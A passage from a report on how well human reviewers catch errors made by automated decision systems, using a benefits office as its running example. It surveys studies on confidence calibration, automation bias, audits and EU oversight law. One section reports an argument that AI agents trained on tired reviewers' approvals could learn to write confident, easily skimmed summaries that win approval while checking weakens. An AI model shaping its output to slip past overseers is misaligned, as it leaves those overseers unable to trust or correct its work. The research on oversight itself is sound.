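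When the advice was correct, 65.2% of answers were right in the group that answered first and 66.2% in the other. That difference could easily be chance, but it still matters to the office because most of its software's decisions are correct. If both differences carried over to 1,000 refusals, 50 of them unjustified, reviewers who answered first would get about eight more of the unjustified refusals right and nine or ten fewer of the justified ones. Overall accuracy would hardly change, so the office would have to weigh the misses it avoided against the extra false alarms.

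Judging before seeing the AI's advice helped the trainee teachers, but not the physicians and medical students whom Schlicker and colleagues tested on heart sounds. The physicians and students who judged first did worse once the AI was always wrong. The teachers could reread a written scenario and had to choose a reason as well as an answer, which may have made their first answers easier to defend. The physicians had also heard that their AI was 96% accurate. Even among the teachers, misleading advice led to a switch from a right answer to a wrong one in 10% of cases.

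People seem less likely to switch to an AI's answer when they are confident in their own. In the puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, students whose answer differed from the AI's switched 82% of the time if they had rated their confidence at 1 out of 5, but 36% of the time if they had rated it at 5. The link between confidence and switching remained after the researchers allowed for whether the student and the AI were right. So answering first protects a reviewer from adopting the AI's errors mainly when she is confident in her answer, and an overconfident reviewer will also keep her own wrong answers.

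### Practising with feedback, bets and counterarguments

*Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of training people's confidence. In an experiment without AI help, 241 people read short profiles, with details such as occupation and years of education, and predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. After ten practice profiles, participants judged 20 more and rated their confidence each time.

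| Method | What participants did | Calibration error compared with no training |
|---|---|---|
| Considering the opposite | Before rating their confidence, named features that favoured the other answer and the likeliest reason they might be wrong | Lower |
| Betting | Staked up to 10 coins on each answer before rating their confidence | No detectable difference |
| Feedback | First judged 20 extra profiles, learned after each whether they were right and whether their confidence fitted the result, then saw a chart of their confidence against their accuracy | Lower |

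All three groups were also more accurate than the untrained group, so some of the improvement in calibration may again have come from getting more answers right. The feedback group had also practised on 20 more profiles than the other groups.

The design of the bets may explain their weak effect. A winning bet paid as much as the participant had staked, so someone who was 60% sure and someone who was 95% sure would both earn the most on average by betting all 10 coins. The largest stake was also worth only five cents. A proper scoring rule would fix the payout problem, but it gives people no information about how sure they ought to be, and *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* cites earlier research in which such rules failed to improve calibration.

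Considering the opposite is the easiest of the three methods for an office to adopt, because it needs no files with known answers. Before the reviewer rates her confidence, she answers one more question: "If this refusal is unjustified, what is the most likely reason?" On the file with the redundancy payment, this might prompt her to check whether every payment belongs in the total. She has to think of the opposing argument herself, whereas in a debate someone else supplies it. Participants found this method more complex and mentally demanding than the others. A reviewer with a backlog might soon start giving the same answer, such as "income may be wrong", on every file.

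Ma and colleagues also asked participants whether their confidence had been appropriate. The untrained group, which was the worst calibrated, gave more favourable answers than the people who had received feedback or considered the opposite. An office therefore shouldn't judge a training course by asking reviewers whether it worked.

The researchers then tested whether feedback helps people who work with an AI. Of 117 new participants, 57 went through the feedback session. All participants made a prediction, saw the answer and stated confidence of an AI that was right 75% of the time, and then made a final prediction. The trained group's first predictions were better calibrated and more accurate than the untrained group's, with 78% correct. Trained people gave fewer wrong final answers than untrained people when the AI was right, but the researchers detected no difference when it was wrong.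 The graphs in the experiment on uncrewed vehicles had the same one-sided benefit.

Trained people were also more inclined to choose the more confident answer, whether their own or the AI's. That is sensible if both are well calibrated, but it led them to make more errors than untrained people when the AI was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence.

A later experiment suggests that feedback is less effective. In *Beyond Awareness*, Cau and Spano (2025) gave 159 people similar feedback on 20 income predictions, then asked them for 20 more without it. A third of the participants worked alone on the second set. Another third answered first and then saw an AI's answer. For the rest, the form of the AI's help depended on how confident and accurate they had been while receiving feedback.

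| | Accuracy, first 20 | Accuracy, last 20 | Calibration error, first 20 | Calibration error, last 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 60% | 19 points | 19 points |
| AI's answer after their own | 63% | 70% | 19 points | 9 points |
| AI's help adapted to the person | 61% | 67% | 22 points | 13 points |

Feedback alone had no detectable effect. Of the 53 people who worked without AI, 42 were overconfident on the first set and 44 on the second. This doesn't quite contradict Ma and colleagues, who compared trained and untrained people on the same questions. Cau and Spano had no untrained group, so they can't rule out that the second set was harder and that people would have done worse on it without the feedback.

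In the independent-first group (the second row of the table), the average calibration error fell from 16 points on people's first answers to 9 points once they had seen the AI's, but they had mostly adopted its answers. Among the 49 who had been overconfident during the feedback, 88% of final answers agreed with the AI, and they were wrong in 86% of the cases where the AI was wrong. A benefits office with such reviewers would have good calibration figures but would still approve most of its software's mistakes.

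The researchers also looked for personality traits associated with good calibration. People who enjoy thinking hard rated their own ability more highly but were no more accurate. People who are willing to revise their opinions got more answers right (68% compared with 63%) but were not detectably better calibrated. A personality questionnaire therefore seems a poor way to pick reviewers whose confidence an office can rely on.

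Feedback based on too few files can also mislead a reviewer. Someone who is 80% sure of every verdict, and right 80% of the time in the long run, will get between 13 and 19 verdicts right in about 95% of 20-file batches. She would appear 15 points overconfident if she got 13 right and 15 points underconfident if she got 19 right. If the office treated any gap of more than 5 points as miscalibration, it would wrongly correct her after about 40% of batches.

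Ma and colleagues' system had a similar problem. It labelled any confident mistake "overconfident", although one answer isn't enough to show overconfidence. An office that adopts this method would do better to tell reviewers after each file only whether they were right, and to comment on their confidence only in a summary of at least 100 verdicts.

### Showing how confident the system is

Many systems can show a confidence level beside each decision, such as "98% certain" or "61% certain". These numbers can help the reviewer choose which decisions to check most carefully if wrong decisions tend to get lower numbers than correct ones.

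In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested how an AI's stated confidence affects whether people benefit from its advice. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each one alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI, labelled as highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could change their answer. The advice was right on ten puzzles. On eight puzzles, the label was helpful, with high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. On another seven, the researchers reversed this to make the label misleading. After participants saw the advice, their accuracy rose by 20 percentage points with the helpful labels and by only 2 with the misleading ones.

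People tended to accept wrong advice that came with high confidence and reject correct advice that came with low confidence. But they hardly noticed the difference in quality, rating the AI's usefulness at 2.21 out of 4 with helpful confidence labels and 2.09 with misleading ones. The helpful and misleading labels appeared on different puzzles, which may account for some of the gap in accuracy.

The confidence an AI displays also affects how sure people feel. In an experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their confidence in their own decisions from 1 to 7. Their ratings averaged about 0.25 points higher when the AI expressed high certainty than when it expressed low certainty, and about 0.14 points higher when its advice was right than when it was wrong. Both differences are small, but the AI's stated certainty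 influenced people's confidence more than the correctness of its advice did.

#### Drifting towards the machine's confidence

Confidence alignment is the tendency of people who work together to become similarly sure of their judgements. Psychologists first observed it between people, and *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it also happens when people work with an AI. 270 people each made 40 income predictions alone, then 40 with an AI, then another 40 alone. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its average confidence was also 80%. The participants' accuracy was about 64% and didn't detectably change.

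During the middle stage, people's confidence in their own first answers moved closer to 80%. Part of that shift remained when they went back to working alone. It made no detectable difference whether the AI advised them, shared the decision with them, or decided by itself while they watched. A reviewer's confidence might therefore move toward her software's even if she never consciously takes its advice.

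The drift was even stronger for final answers. Among people the AI advised, average confidence differed from the AI's by about 8 points before they saw its answer and 3 points afterwards. That can be reasonable, since someone who agrees with a system that is right 80% of the time has good reason to be about 80% sure. But people also became more confident in their own unaided judgement, which had not improved.

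The drift can help or harm, depending on how confident a person is at the start. If she is right 64% of the time, moving towards 80% confidence makes her calibration worse if she starts at 70% and better if she starts at 90%. In the middle stage, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards the AI's confidence would make them more overconfident. More accurate people were slightly more confident than others before the AI appeared, but this relation was no longer detectable afterwards.

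Telling people after each prediction whether they were right weakened the drift towards the AI, and the researchers couldn't detect any lasting effect once people worked alone again. However, nobody in the experiment completed all three stages without an AI. Most people's confidence started below 80%, so if practice alone raised it, the rise would look like drift towards the AI.

#### Learning to correct the machine's confidence

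Reviewers might cope with a badly calibrated system if they could learn to discount the confidence it displays. Li and Steyvers (2026) tested this with 200 people in *Learning to Trust*. In each of 50 trials, participants watched coloured dots for a second, saw an AI's answer to which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that answer, and judged whether the AI was right. They were told immediately whether their judgement was correct. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the AI's confidence was the only clue.

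| The AI's stated confidence | Judgements right, first ten | Judgements right, last ten |
|---|---|---|
| About right on average | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (surer when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for an overconfident AI. At first they believed 62% of its wrong answers, but by the end they believed only 19%. The reversed display, in which high confidence signaled a probable error, was much harder to learn. Of the people who saw it, 44% never learned to use it well, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. They had presumably expected confident answers to be good ones and couldn't stop assuming so.

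The task was unusually easy to learn from. The AI's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones so well that an ideal observer could have judged 97% of them correctly, and half the answers were wrong, so people saw plenty of mistakes. In a benefits office where 5% of refusals are unjustified, 50 refusals would include only two or three errors, and the reviewer might never hear about them. The office could instead train reviewers on old decisions, showing the displayed confidence and the known result for each, and include far more errors than usual. It is unknown whether this training would also make reviewers better at judging themselves, because the experiment measured only how people judge an AI.

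#### A cautious display as a teacher

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* argues that people can learn better from a display that understates the AI's accuracy than from one that shows it correctly. Hegeman and colleagues first had 300 novices judge images of blood cells and gave them the right answer after each one. The novices then practised with an AI that was right about 94% of the time, seeing its prediction after each of their own judgements. Finally, they judged more cells without the AI or the answers.

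Everyone saw predictions from the same AI, but in different forms. One group saw only the AI's answer, "cancerous" or "not cancerous". Another saw probabilities that matched the AI's accuracy, which were mostly close to 0% or 100%. The third saw the AI's original probabilities, which were less extreme because the researchers had trained it on human judgements.

Only the third group became better calibrated. Its expected calibration error fell by almost 5 points, while that of the other two groups barely changed. At first, nearly half of people's ratings were 10% or lower or 90% or higher. In the third group, this share fell below 40%. Accuracy rose by 3 or 4 points in all three groups, with no detectable difference between them. The third group also did not become detectably better than the others at separating cancerous cells from healthy ones. Most of the gain in calibration therefore seems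 to have come from less extreme ratings overall.

The argument behind this result is that a single displayed probability may not be able to both describe how reliable the AI is and show a learner how confident to be. An AI that is nearly always right should nearly always display high confidence, but a novice who is right 70% of the time shouldn't copy that confidence. The confidence alignment that harmed most participants in the experiment by Li and colleagues can help if the AI displays lower confidence.

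This doesn't conflict with the poor results of the misleading labels in the logic puzzles. Those labels gave wrong answers high confidence and right ones low confidence, whereas Hegeman and colleagues' cautious display understated the AI's certainty but could still show which cells were harder to judge. The cautious display also suits only people who start out overconfident. It would presumably worsen the mismatch for a reviewer who is right on 90% of her files but only 75% confident. Because people tend to reject right advice that comes with low confidence, a cautious display seems better suited to training than to daily work.

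### Tutorials and warnings

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) was an early attempt to correct people's opinion of their own skill. In the study, 249 people were given logical reasoning questions and an AI's advice. Participants who overestimated their performance relied on the AI too little. Some participants took a tutorial that showed them the correct answers and explained why any wrong choices they had made were wrong.

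After the tutorial, people judged their own performance much more accurately. Those who had overestimated themselves also became better at deciding when to follow the AI, but those who had underestimated themselves became worse at it and gave fewer right answers. The researchers suggest that this second group learned how good they were and then thought themselves better than the AI. Across all participants, the tutorial didn't detectably improve reliance or performance. Judging one's own skill accurately therefore doesn't guarantee better decisions, and training all reviewers to be less confident, or all of them to be more confident, may make some of their decisions worse. Participants assessed their performance over a whole set of questions, so the results don't show whether they knew which of their answers to doubt.

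A warning is easier to give than a tutorial. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in which people looked for signs of an invented disease in pictures of tissue. The diagnosis depended on which of two cell colours was more common. Participants classified 60 pictures with the help of an AI that made systematic errors, then 25 without it.

In the first experiment, the researchers told some of the 175 students that the AI was wrong 20% of the time and others that it was right 80% of the time. The statements are equivalent, but students who read about the errors followed fewer wrong suggestions and carried less of the AI's bias into the pictures they classified alone. In the second experiment, a general warning that AI systems can be mistaken or biased also reduced this carry-over.

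The third experiment added a group that read the warning and worked without an AI. People who had both the warning and the AI made more errors than this group, on a task that people can do well by themselves. The warning gave some protection, but the AI's wrong advice still did harm. There was no detectable difference in results between an AI that tended to miss the disease and one that tended to report it when it was absent.

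An office can easily apply the first result by telling reviewers "about one refusal in 20 is wrong" instead of "the system is 95% accurate". But a warning can't help reviewers find errors that the file doesn't reveal, and it might lead them to flag more refusals that were justified. The results are about people's classifications, so they don't show that a warning makes reviewers better at judging how sure to be.

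### What each method changes

The table compares how each method affects average confidence, metacognitive sensitivity (whether people are more confident when they are right) and the detection of wrong advice or decisions. "Not established" means the experiments described here don't settle the question.

| Method | Average confidence | Metacognitive sensitivity | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent-first review | Almost unchanged among trainee teachers | Almost unchanged | Better among trainee teachers, no better among physicians |
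| Considering the opposite | Better matched to accuracy | Not established | More accurate without AI; effect on AI errors not established |
| Feedback on confidence | Better matched in one experiment, unchanged in another | Not established | No detectable gain when the AI was wrong |
| Displaying the system's confidence | Moves towards the system's | Not established | Better if the system is less sure when wrong, worse if it is surer |
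| Practice with a cautious display | Less extreme | No detectable advantage over other displays | No detectable advantage over other displays |
| Tutorial on one's own skill | Self-assessment more accurate | Not established | No detectable overall gain; depends on where people start |
| Warning about errors | Not established | Not established | Fewer wrong suggestions followed, but more errors than without AI |

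The results in the metacognitive sensitivity column are the most disappointing, because an office that wants to send doubtful verdicts to a second reviewer depends on this sensitivity. A method that only lowers every rating by 10 points does not improve it. An office that rechecks verdicts rated below 70% could skip the training and recheck those below 80% instead, with the same result.

Independent-first review is the best-supported method for an office worried mainly about misses, even though it failed with the physicians. It combines easily with the question about the most likely reason for an error, because a reviewer can answer that question before she sees the software's decision. The office should try the combination on seeded cases and count misses and false alarms separately, because a better calibration score could mean only that its reviewers have started to agree with the software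 more often.

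## Deciding how much weight confidence may carry

If a second reviewer checks the 30 refusals that Dora approved at 70% confidence, she will see six of Dora's 20 misses. If she instead checks 30 of Dora's 170 approvals chosen at random, she will see about 3.5 on average.

### A second look at doubtful approvals

| Approvals that a second reviewer checks | Misses among them | Detection rate if she catches all of them | Detection rate if she catches half |
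|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 30 at random | about 3.5 | 59% | 54% |
| The 30 doubtful ones | 6 | 65% | 57.5% |
| All 170 | 20 | 100% | 75% |

Choosing by confidence reaches more misses for the same work, but the doubtful group had only six, so the advantage could be luck. If the second reviewer raises false alarms as often as Dora, she would also wrongly object to one or two of the 24 sound refusals in that group.

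Dora's ratings can therefore help decide which files to recheck first, but they don't show that the remaining files were decided correctly. The files that nobody rechecks still contain 14 unjustified refusals, and could contain more if her confident approvals are less accurate than she thinks.

| Share of her confident approvals that are right | 90%, as she states | 80% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses among the 140 confident approvals | 14 | 28 | 42 |
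| Misses among the 30 doubtful approvals | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Misses among 30 random approvals | 3.5 | 6 | 8.5 |
| Highest possible detection rate after rechecking the doubtful ones | 65% | 48% | 38% |

In the middle column, selecting files by confidence works no better than chance, and in the last column it works worse than chance. Yet the second reviewer reads the same 30 files and finds at most the same six errors each time, so the office could not detect the problem from her results.

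The second reviewer will find errors less often at work than in the test. If Dora behaves the same way when only 5% of refusals are unjustified, Dora will make about 150 doubtful approvals in 1,000 refusals, and seven or eight of them will be misses. That is one miss in 20 files, compared with one in five in the test. The second reviewer may become less ready to flag files as a result, as people did in the visual search experiments when targets were rare.

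How much second review an office needs depends on more than accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

The second reviewer should not see Dora's verdict or know why they received the file. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), an AI withheld its prediction on some cases, and clinicians who knew this missed more of the conditions they were looking for. A label such as "first reviewer unsure" might also change the second reviewer's errors. Mixing files that first reviewers were unsure about with files they were confident about, and labelling none of them, avoids this problem.

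A small office with no second reviewer can ask the same person to judge a doubtful file again some weeks later. In *How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement*, Litvinova, Kurvers and colleagues (2022) analysed the diagnoses of 102 radiologists who read the same mammograms twice, three to nine months apart. The radiologists typically changed their diagnosis in about a fifth of cases, and more often when they had been unsure the first time. When a radiologist's two diagnoses conflicted, the more confident diagnosis was right more often than one picked at random.

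### A second opinion on flags

Some offices may prefer to send flags to a second person instead, because a flag is a visible disagreement with the software. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar rule on ten sets of existing judgements for tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. A person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides. The rule was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice.

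Despite that average, the rule poses a danger for the benefits office. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person rejected the AI's answer in only 47% of cases. People who saw the AI's advice and made the final decision themselves kept their correct answer in 80% of such cases. The rule still did better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time, and second reviewers sided with it in 71% of the disagreements where it was right.

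If the office let a second reviewer overrule Dora's flags, and the same rates applied, only nine or ten of her 20 correct flags would stand. Her detection rate would fall from 50% to about 24%, while her false alarms would drop from ten to three. The rule would not catch any of her 20 misses, since she and the software agreed on those. It seems safer to treat a flag as a reason to rework the case from the original documents than as one vote out of three.

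### Random audits of confident approvals

The office can only find out whether high confidence ratings on approvals are justified by reworking some of those approvals. The auditor should pick them at random and reach her own result before she sees the earlier verdict. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also recommends auditing a sample of cases where reviewers agreed with the system, to check for rubber-stamping, and requiring reviewers to give a reason whether they agree or disagree. The reason helps the auditor see whether a reviewer checked the payslips or only the total.

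An audit has to be fairly large to be informative. If 10% of confident approvals are wrong, a sample of 100 will contain between 5 and 16 errors about 19 times out of 20. If 20% are wrong, the range is 12 to 28, so 100 files will usually be enough to tell the two rates apart. Thirty files are too few to do this reliably, because they would contain three errors on average at the lower rate and six at the higher, and either number could occur by chance at either rate.

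The audit needs even more files at a realistic error rate. Dora's test results imply that about 2.3% of her confident approvals would be wrong if 5% of refusals were unjustified. An auditor who reworked 60 of these approvals and found no errors could conclude only that the true error rate was probably below 5%. She would need about 300 files without an error to conclude that it was probably below 1%. Most offices will have to combine files from several months and several reviewers to get that many.

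### Correcting a reviewer's ratings from past results

If an office knows how often a reviewer is right at each confidence rating, it can replace her rating with that accuracy. When Dora flags a refusal at 90% confidence, the office can record 73%, her accuracy on such files in the test. But as Carla's results showed, the correction holds only for files with a share of errors similar to the test's. The last column below assumes that Dora flags and rates refusals at work exactly as she did in the test.

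| Dora's verdict and rating | Right in the test, with 20% unjustified | Right at work, with 5% unjustified |
|---|---|---|
| Approve, 90% | 90% | 98% |
| Approve, 70% | 80% | 95% |
| Flag, 90% | 73% | 37% |
| Flag, 70% | 60% | 24% |

A manager who sees the last column might dismiss the 24% flags as noise, although one household in four behind them is owed money.

The office should correct confidence ratings separately for approvals and flags, base the corrections on a few hundred verdicts, and recalculate them after any change in the software or the kind of applicant. It should also keep the original ratings. If Dora learns that the office marks her 90% down to 73%, she may start writing 100%, and the correction will no longer fit her ratings.

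Even after correction, Dora's confident and doubtful approvals differ by only three points at work, so they remain hard to tell apart.

### Combining several reviewers by confidence

When three reviewers judge the same file and disagree, the office can count their votes equally or give more weight to the more confident reviewers. *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition* gives the best weight for each vote under ideal conditions as log(C / (1 − C)), where C is the chance that the vote is right. C can be a reviewer's overall accuracy or her confidence in that case.

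With natural logarithms, a flag at 90% has a weight of 2.2 and an approval at 70% has a weight of 0.85. One reviewer who flags at 90% therefore outvotes two who approve at 70%. If she is right only 70% of the time when she writes "90%", her weight should also be 0.85 and the other two should win. The formula assumes that confidence ratings are accurate and that reviewers' mistakes are unrelated. In this simple form, it also assumes that justified and unjustified refusals are equally common.

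Real groups differ in how well they meet the first condition. In *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting*, Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues (2024) simulated groups of three to nine family doctors who had diagnosed the same fictitious patients. A group's most common diagnosis was clearly more accurate than the average doctor's. Taking the most confident doctor's diagnosis helped only marginally on written cases and not at all on patients played by actors, where confidence and accuracy were unrelated. Taking the most experienced doctor's diagnosis generally reduced accuracy.

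In *Unity Is Intelligence*, a study of people reading heart traces, more confident readers were more accurate, and weighting by confidence gave the best results. An office should therefore check whether its own more confident reviewers are more accurate before it weights their votes by confidence. Until then, equal votes are a sensible default, since *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* reports that equal votes work well unless members differ substantially in accuracy.

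The office should do the weighting itself instead of leaving it to a discussion. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026), 89 people judged the direction of moving dots with help from seven artificial advisers. Participants gave too much weight to their own judgement and confidence, even when the researchers had told them how accurate and well calibrated they and the adviser were.

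### Choosing reviewers by tested ability

Reviewers can differ so much in ability that choosing the right people may help more than adjusting their ratings. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* reports that people get 10–30% of judgements wrong on average when they compare photographs of unfamiliar faces. Individuals range from nearly perfect to barely better than guessing.

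Dobolyi, Greenspan and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of face recognition ability and race*, compared people's judgements of how similar faces were with the output of six recognition systems. Nearly 4,000 people took a standard test of face recognition (CU Boulder Today, *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?*, 2026). High scorers agreed with the systems most. Roddel (2026), in *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?*, puts the difference at 15% or more, depending on the system. Dobolyi told CU Boulder Today that an organisation needs to measure how good a person is at the task, just as it does for an AI model.

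That advice is sound, but the study measured agreement about similarity, not the ability to catch a system's mistakes. Someone who sees faces much as the software does may be an excellent judge of faces and still share its errors. An office should choose reviewers by testing them on unjustified decisions its own software made.

The office shouldn't rely on seniority, which failed for the family doctors, or on how sure candidates seem. Scores on a short test also depend partly on luck, so the office should retest the top scorers on new files before giving them a special role. Second review is a good role for them because it covers only a minority of files. In the analysis by Berger and colleagues, the weakest third of first reviewers did 17 percentage points better when someone from the strongest third settled their disagreements with the AI than when they worked with AI advice.

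### Reviewers who make the same confident mistake

A second confident approval adds little evidence if both reviewers went wrong for the same reason. Suppose each reviewer misses 20 of 40 unjustified refusals. If their mistakes are unrelated, about ten refusals will get past both of them. If a persuasive explanation misled them both on the same files, all 20 will get past both, and the second review will catch nothing that the first missed.

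Reviewers can make the same mistake without consulting each other. Litvinova and colleagues found that radiologists were most confident about the mammograms on which other radiologists agreed with them, whether the majority was right or wrong. Confidence thus partly reflects whether colleagues would agree. If a redundancy payment looks like wages to almost everyone in the office, two reviewers will both confidently approve the refusal.

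The same cases may also be hard for both reviewers and software. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, use an invented hospital audit of 1,000 cases to show how to measure this overlap.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 |

The clinician judges each case before seeing the AI's answer. The clinician is wrong on 9.5% of all cases, but on 20% of the cases the AI gets wrong (15 of 75). If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong on about seven cases instead of 15. A hospital that multiplied the two error rates would underestimate by about half how many cases both get wrong.

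Measuring the overlap precisely takes a lot of work. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting an AI if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance. At the error rates in their example, an AI whose errors were unrelated to the clinician's would clearly pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. A benefits office can at least have two reviewers judge the same seeded refusals and count how many both miss.

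Copying makes the reviewers' errors overlap more. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which an AI listed all of a clinician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026) recommends recording each party's first judgement and when each saw the other's, because the final answers alone don't show whether one party copied a mistake or both made it independently. If the log shows copying, the office can hide the first verdict from the second reviewer. If it shows independent errors of the same kind, the second reviewer needs different evidence, such as the original documents without the software's explanation.

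Shared training can also produce shared errors. *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports on 576 medical novices who learned to diagnose lung cancer from scans. Those who had an AI's help during training became more accurate, but they made more errors in common than those who had its help only while doing the task.

### Monitoring the system separately

A reviewer who sees one file at a time can't tell whether the software's error rate has doubled, so somebody else has to monitor that rate. In American unemployment insurance, for example, the US Department of Labor requires state agencies to draw random samples of paid and denied claims every week, and independent investigators audit them. *Workers Denied* (2025), a report by the workers' rights organisation NELP, explains that the audits are meant to find problems across the whole system so that agencies can prevent future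 errors.

The benefits office should sample from all refusals, both those reviewers approved and those they flagged. If it sampled only the approved ones, it couldn't separate how often the software makes errors from how often reviewers miss them.

Gaube and colleagues suggest that senior staff and safety teams should also look for clusters of overrides, changes in processing time, and reports of incidents and near misses. They should do so weekly or monthly, and after an incident or software update. Reviewers should see the results, because their confidence depends on how often they think the software is wrong.

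### Signs that a review process is failing

Suppose reviewers catch 40 of 50 seeded errors in spring and 30 of 50 in autumn, while their average confidence stays at 85%. The true fall in detection could be from about 2 to 38 percentage points, and their confidence ratings did not reflect it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the underlying problem oversight saturation, in which AI agents produce more work than people can examine and scrutiny weakens long before anyone notices a particular failure.

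A drop in flags when the workload rises is another warning sign. If 5% of refusals are unjustified, Dora's test results imply about 84 flags per 1,000. Suppose she raises only 20 per 1,000 during a backlog, while the separate audit still finds 50 unjustified refusals per 1,000. Even if every flag is right, she has caught only 20 of the 50, or 40%. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) applies the same reasoning to someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors, and concludes that this person isn't reviewing it, regardless of the official procedure.

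Most signs also have harmless explanations, which the office can check.

| Warning sign | Possible harmless reason | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stays level while detection of seeded errors falls | The new seeded errors are harder | Results on errors of the same kind and size |
| Flags fall as the workload rises | The software has improved | Its error rate in the separate audit |
| Reviews get shorter while approvals stay level | Better displays save time | Detection of seeded errors before and after the change |
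| Complex files take no longer than simple ones | Specialists handle the complex files | Times for the same reviewer |
| Reviewers stop requesting documents | The files arrive more complete | A sample of files with a document missing |
| Nearly every rating is 90% | The files have become more alike | Whether the remaining low ratings still mark more errors |

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) propose several of these measures, including review time and requests for evidence. They also warn that such records are a form of workplace surveillance, and that people adapt to any number their employer rewards. A reviewer who knows that her review time is measured can leave a file open without reading it.

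A high number of corrections doesn't prove that the review is good. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends reading individual cases alongside the correction rate. It also cautions against treating a low number of objections as a good sign, because people may not know how to object or may fear the consequences.

### Whether overseeing agents erodes the overseer

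Mitchell and colleagues argue that the way companies now design AI agents makes people worse at overseeing them. Users get repeated requests for approval, and because they are usually right to say yes, they stop reading the requests closely. They also do less of the underlying work themselves, so they lose the skill they need when the agent fails. This extends an argument the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made in 1983 about industrial automation.

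The agents may then adapt to weaker oversight. If a company trains an agent on people's approvals, and tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, the agent will learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. Approvals would rise as checking got worse, and reviewers' confidence might rise too.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, while an agent asks her to authorise actions in a long plan already under way. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues accept that both are necessary, but point out that neither cures fatigue and that people rarely read them closely. A third objection is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that training on people's preferences can't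 correct for preferences that reward poor oversight.

The argument is plausible, but the paper doesn't follow reviewers over months to see whether they catch fewer errors. Much of its evidence comes from programmers' own accounts and from research on other uses of automation. There is also evidence that AI help can build skill. In the second lung-cancer experiment by He and colleagues, novices who had AI help on earlier cases did better on later unaided cases and made fewer errors in common.

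Support can also improve review while reviewers are using it. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether debt claims met the requirements for a court ruling against someone who hadn't responded. With an AI assistant that cited passages from the documents, they were more accurate and took 24–34% less time. Their confidence rose by only 2.2 points out of 100, which could be due to chance. The study measured assisted work, so it can't show how the reviewers' own skill would change after a year of assistance.

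These results support keeping human review but changing how it works. Even Dora, who misses half the unjustified refusals, gets 20 households a correction they would otherwise have to fight for. Mitchell and colleagues recommend several measures, most of which don't depend on reviewers noticing their own tiredness: breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and separating the people who approve an output from those who benefit from it.

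The office can test whether its own reviewers' skills are eroding by measuring, every few months, what share of planted errors they catch without the software's help. If that share falls, the reviewers need more practice working without it. If it stays low after practice and a lighter workload, the office should stop counting review as a safeguard for those cases and stop letting the software refuse them automatically, however confident the reviewers are.

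## What the law asks of reviewers and how compliance could be tested

The main rules on human oversight list what reviewers should be able to do but set no standard for how well they must do it. An office whose reviewers miss half the unjustified refusals may therefore still be obeying the law.

### The two main EU rules

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text as amended to July 2026, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override or disregard it, and stop the system.

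High-risk uses include some systems that control access to essential services. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives the example of credit scoring that denies someone a loan. The benefits software would probably count too, but if it only applies fixed rules that people wrote, it may not legally be AI.

Article 14 places duties on the developer, while the office's duty comes from Article 26. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

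These duties don't apply to the office yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already in use by then comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if it doesn't. A city office with old software could therefore have until 2030, and a bank that leaves its loan software largely unchanged might never have to comply with Article 14.

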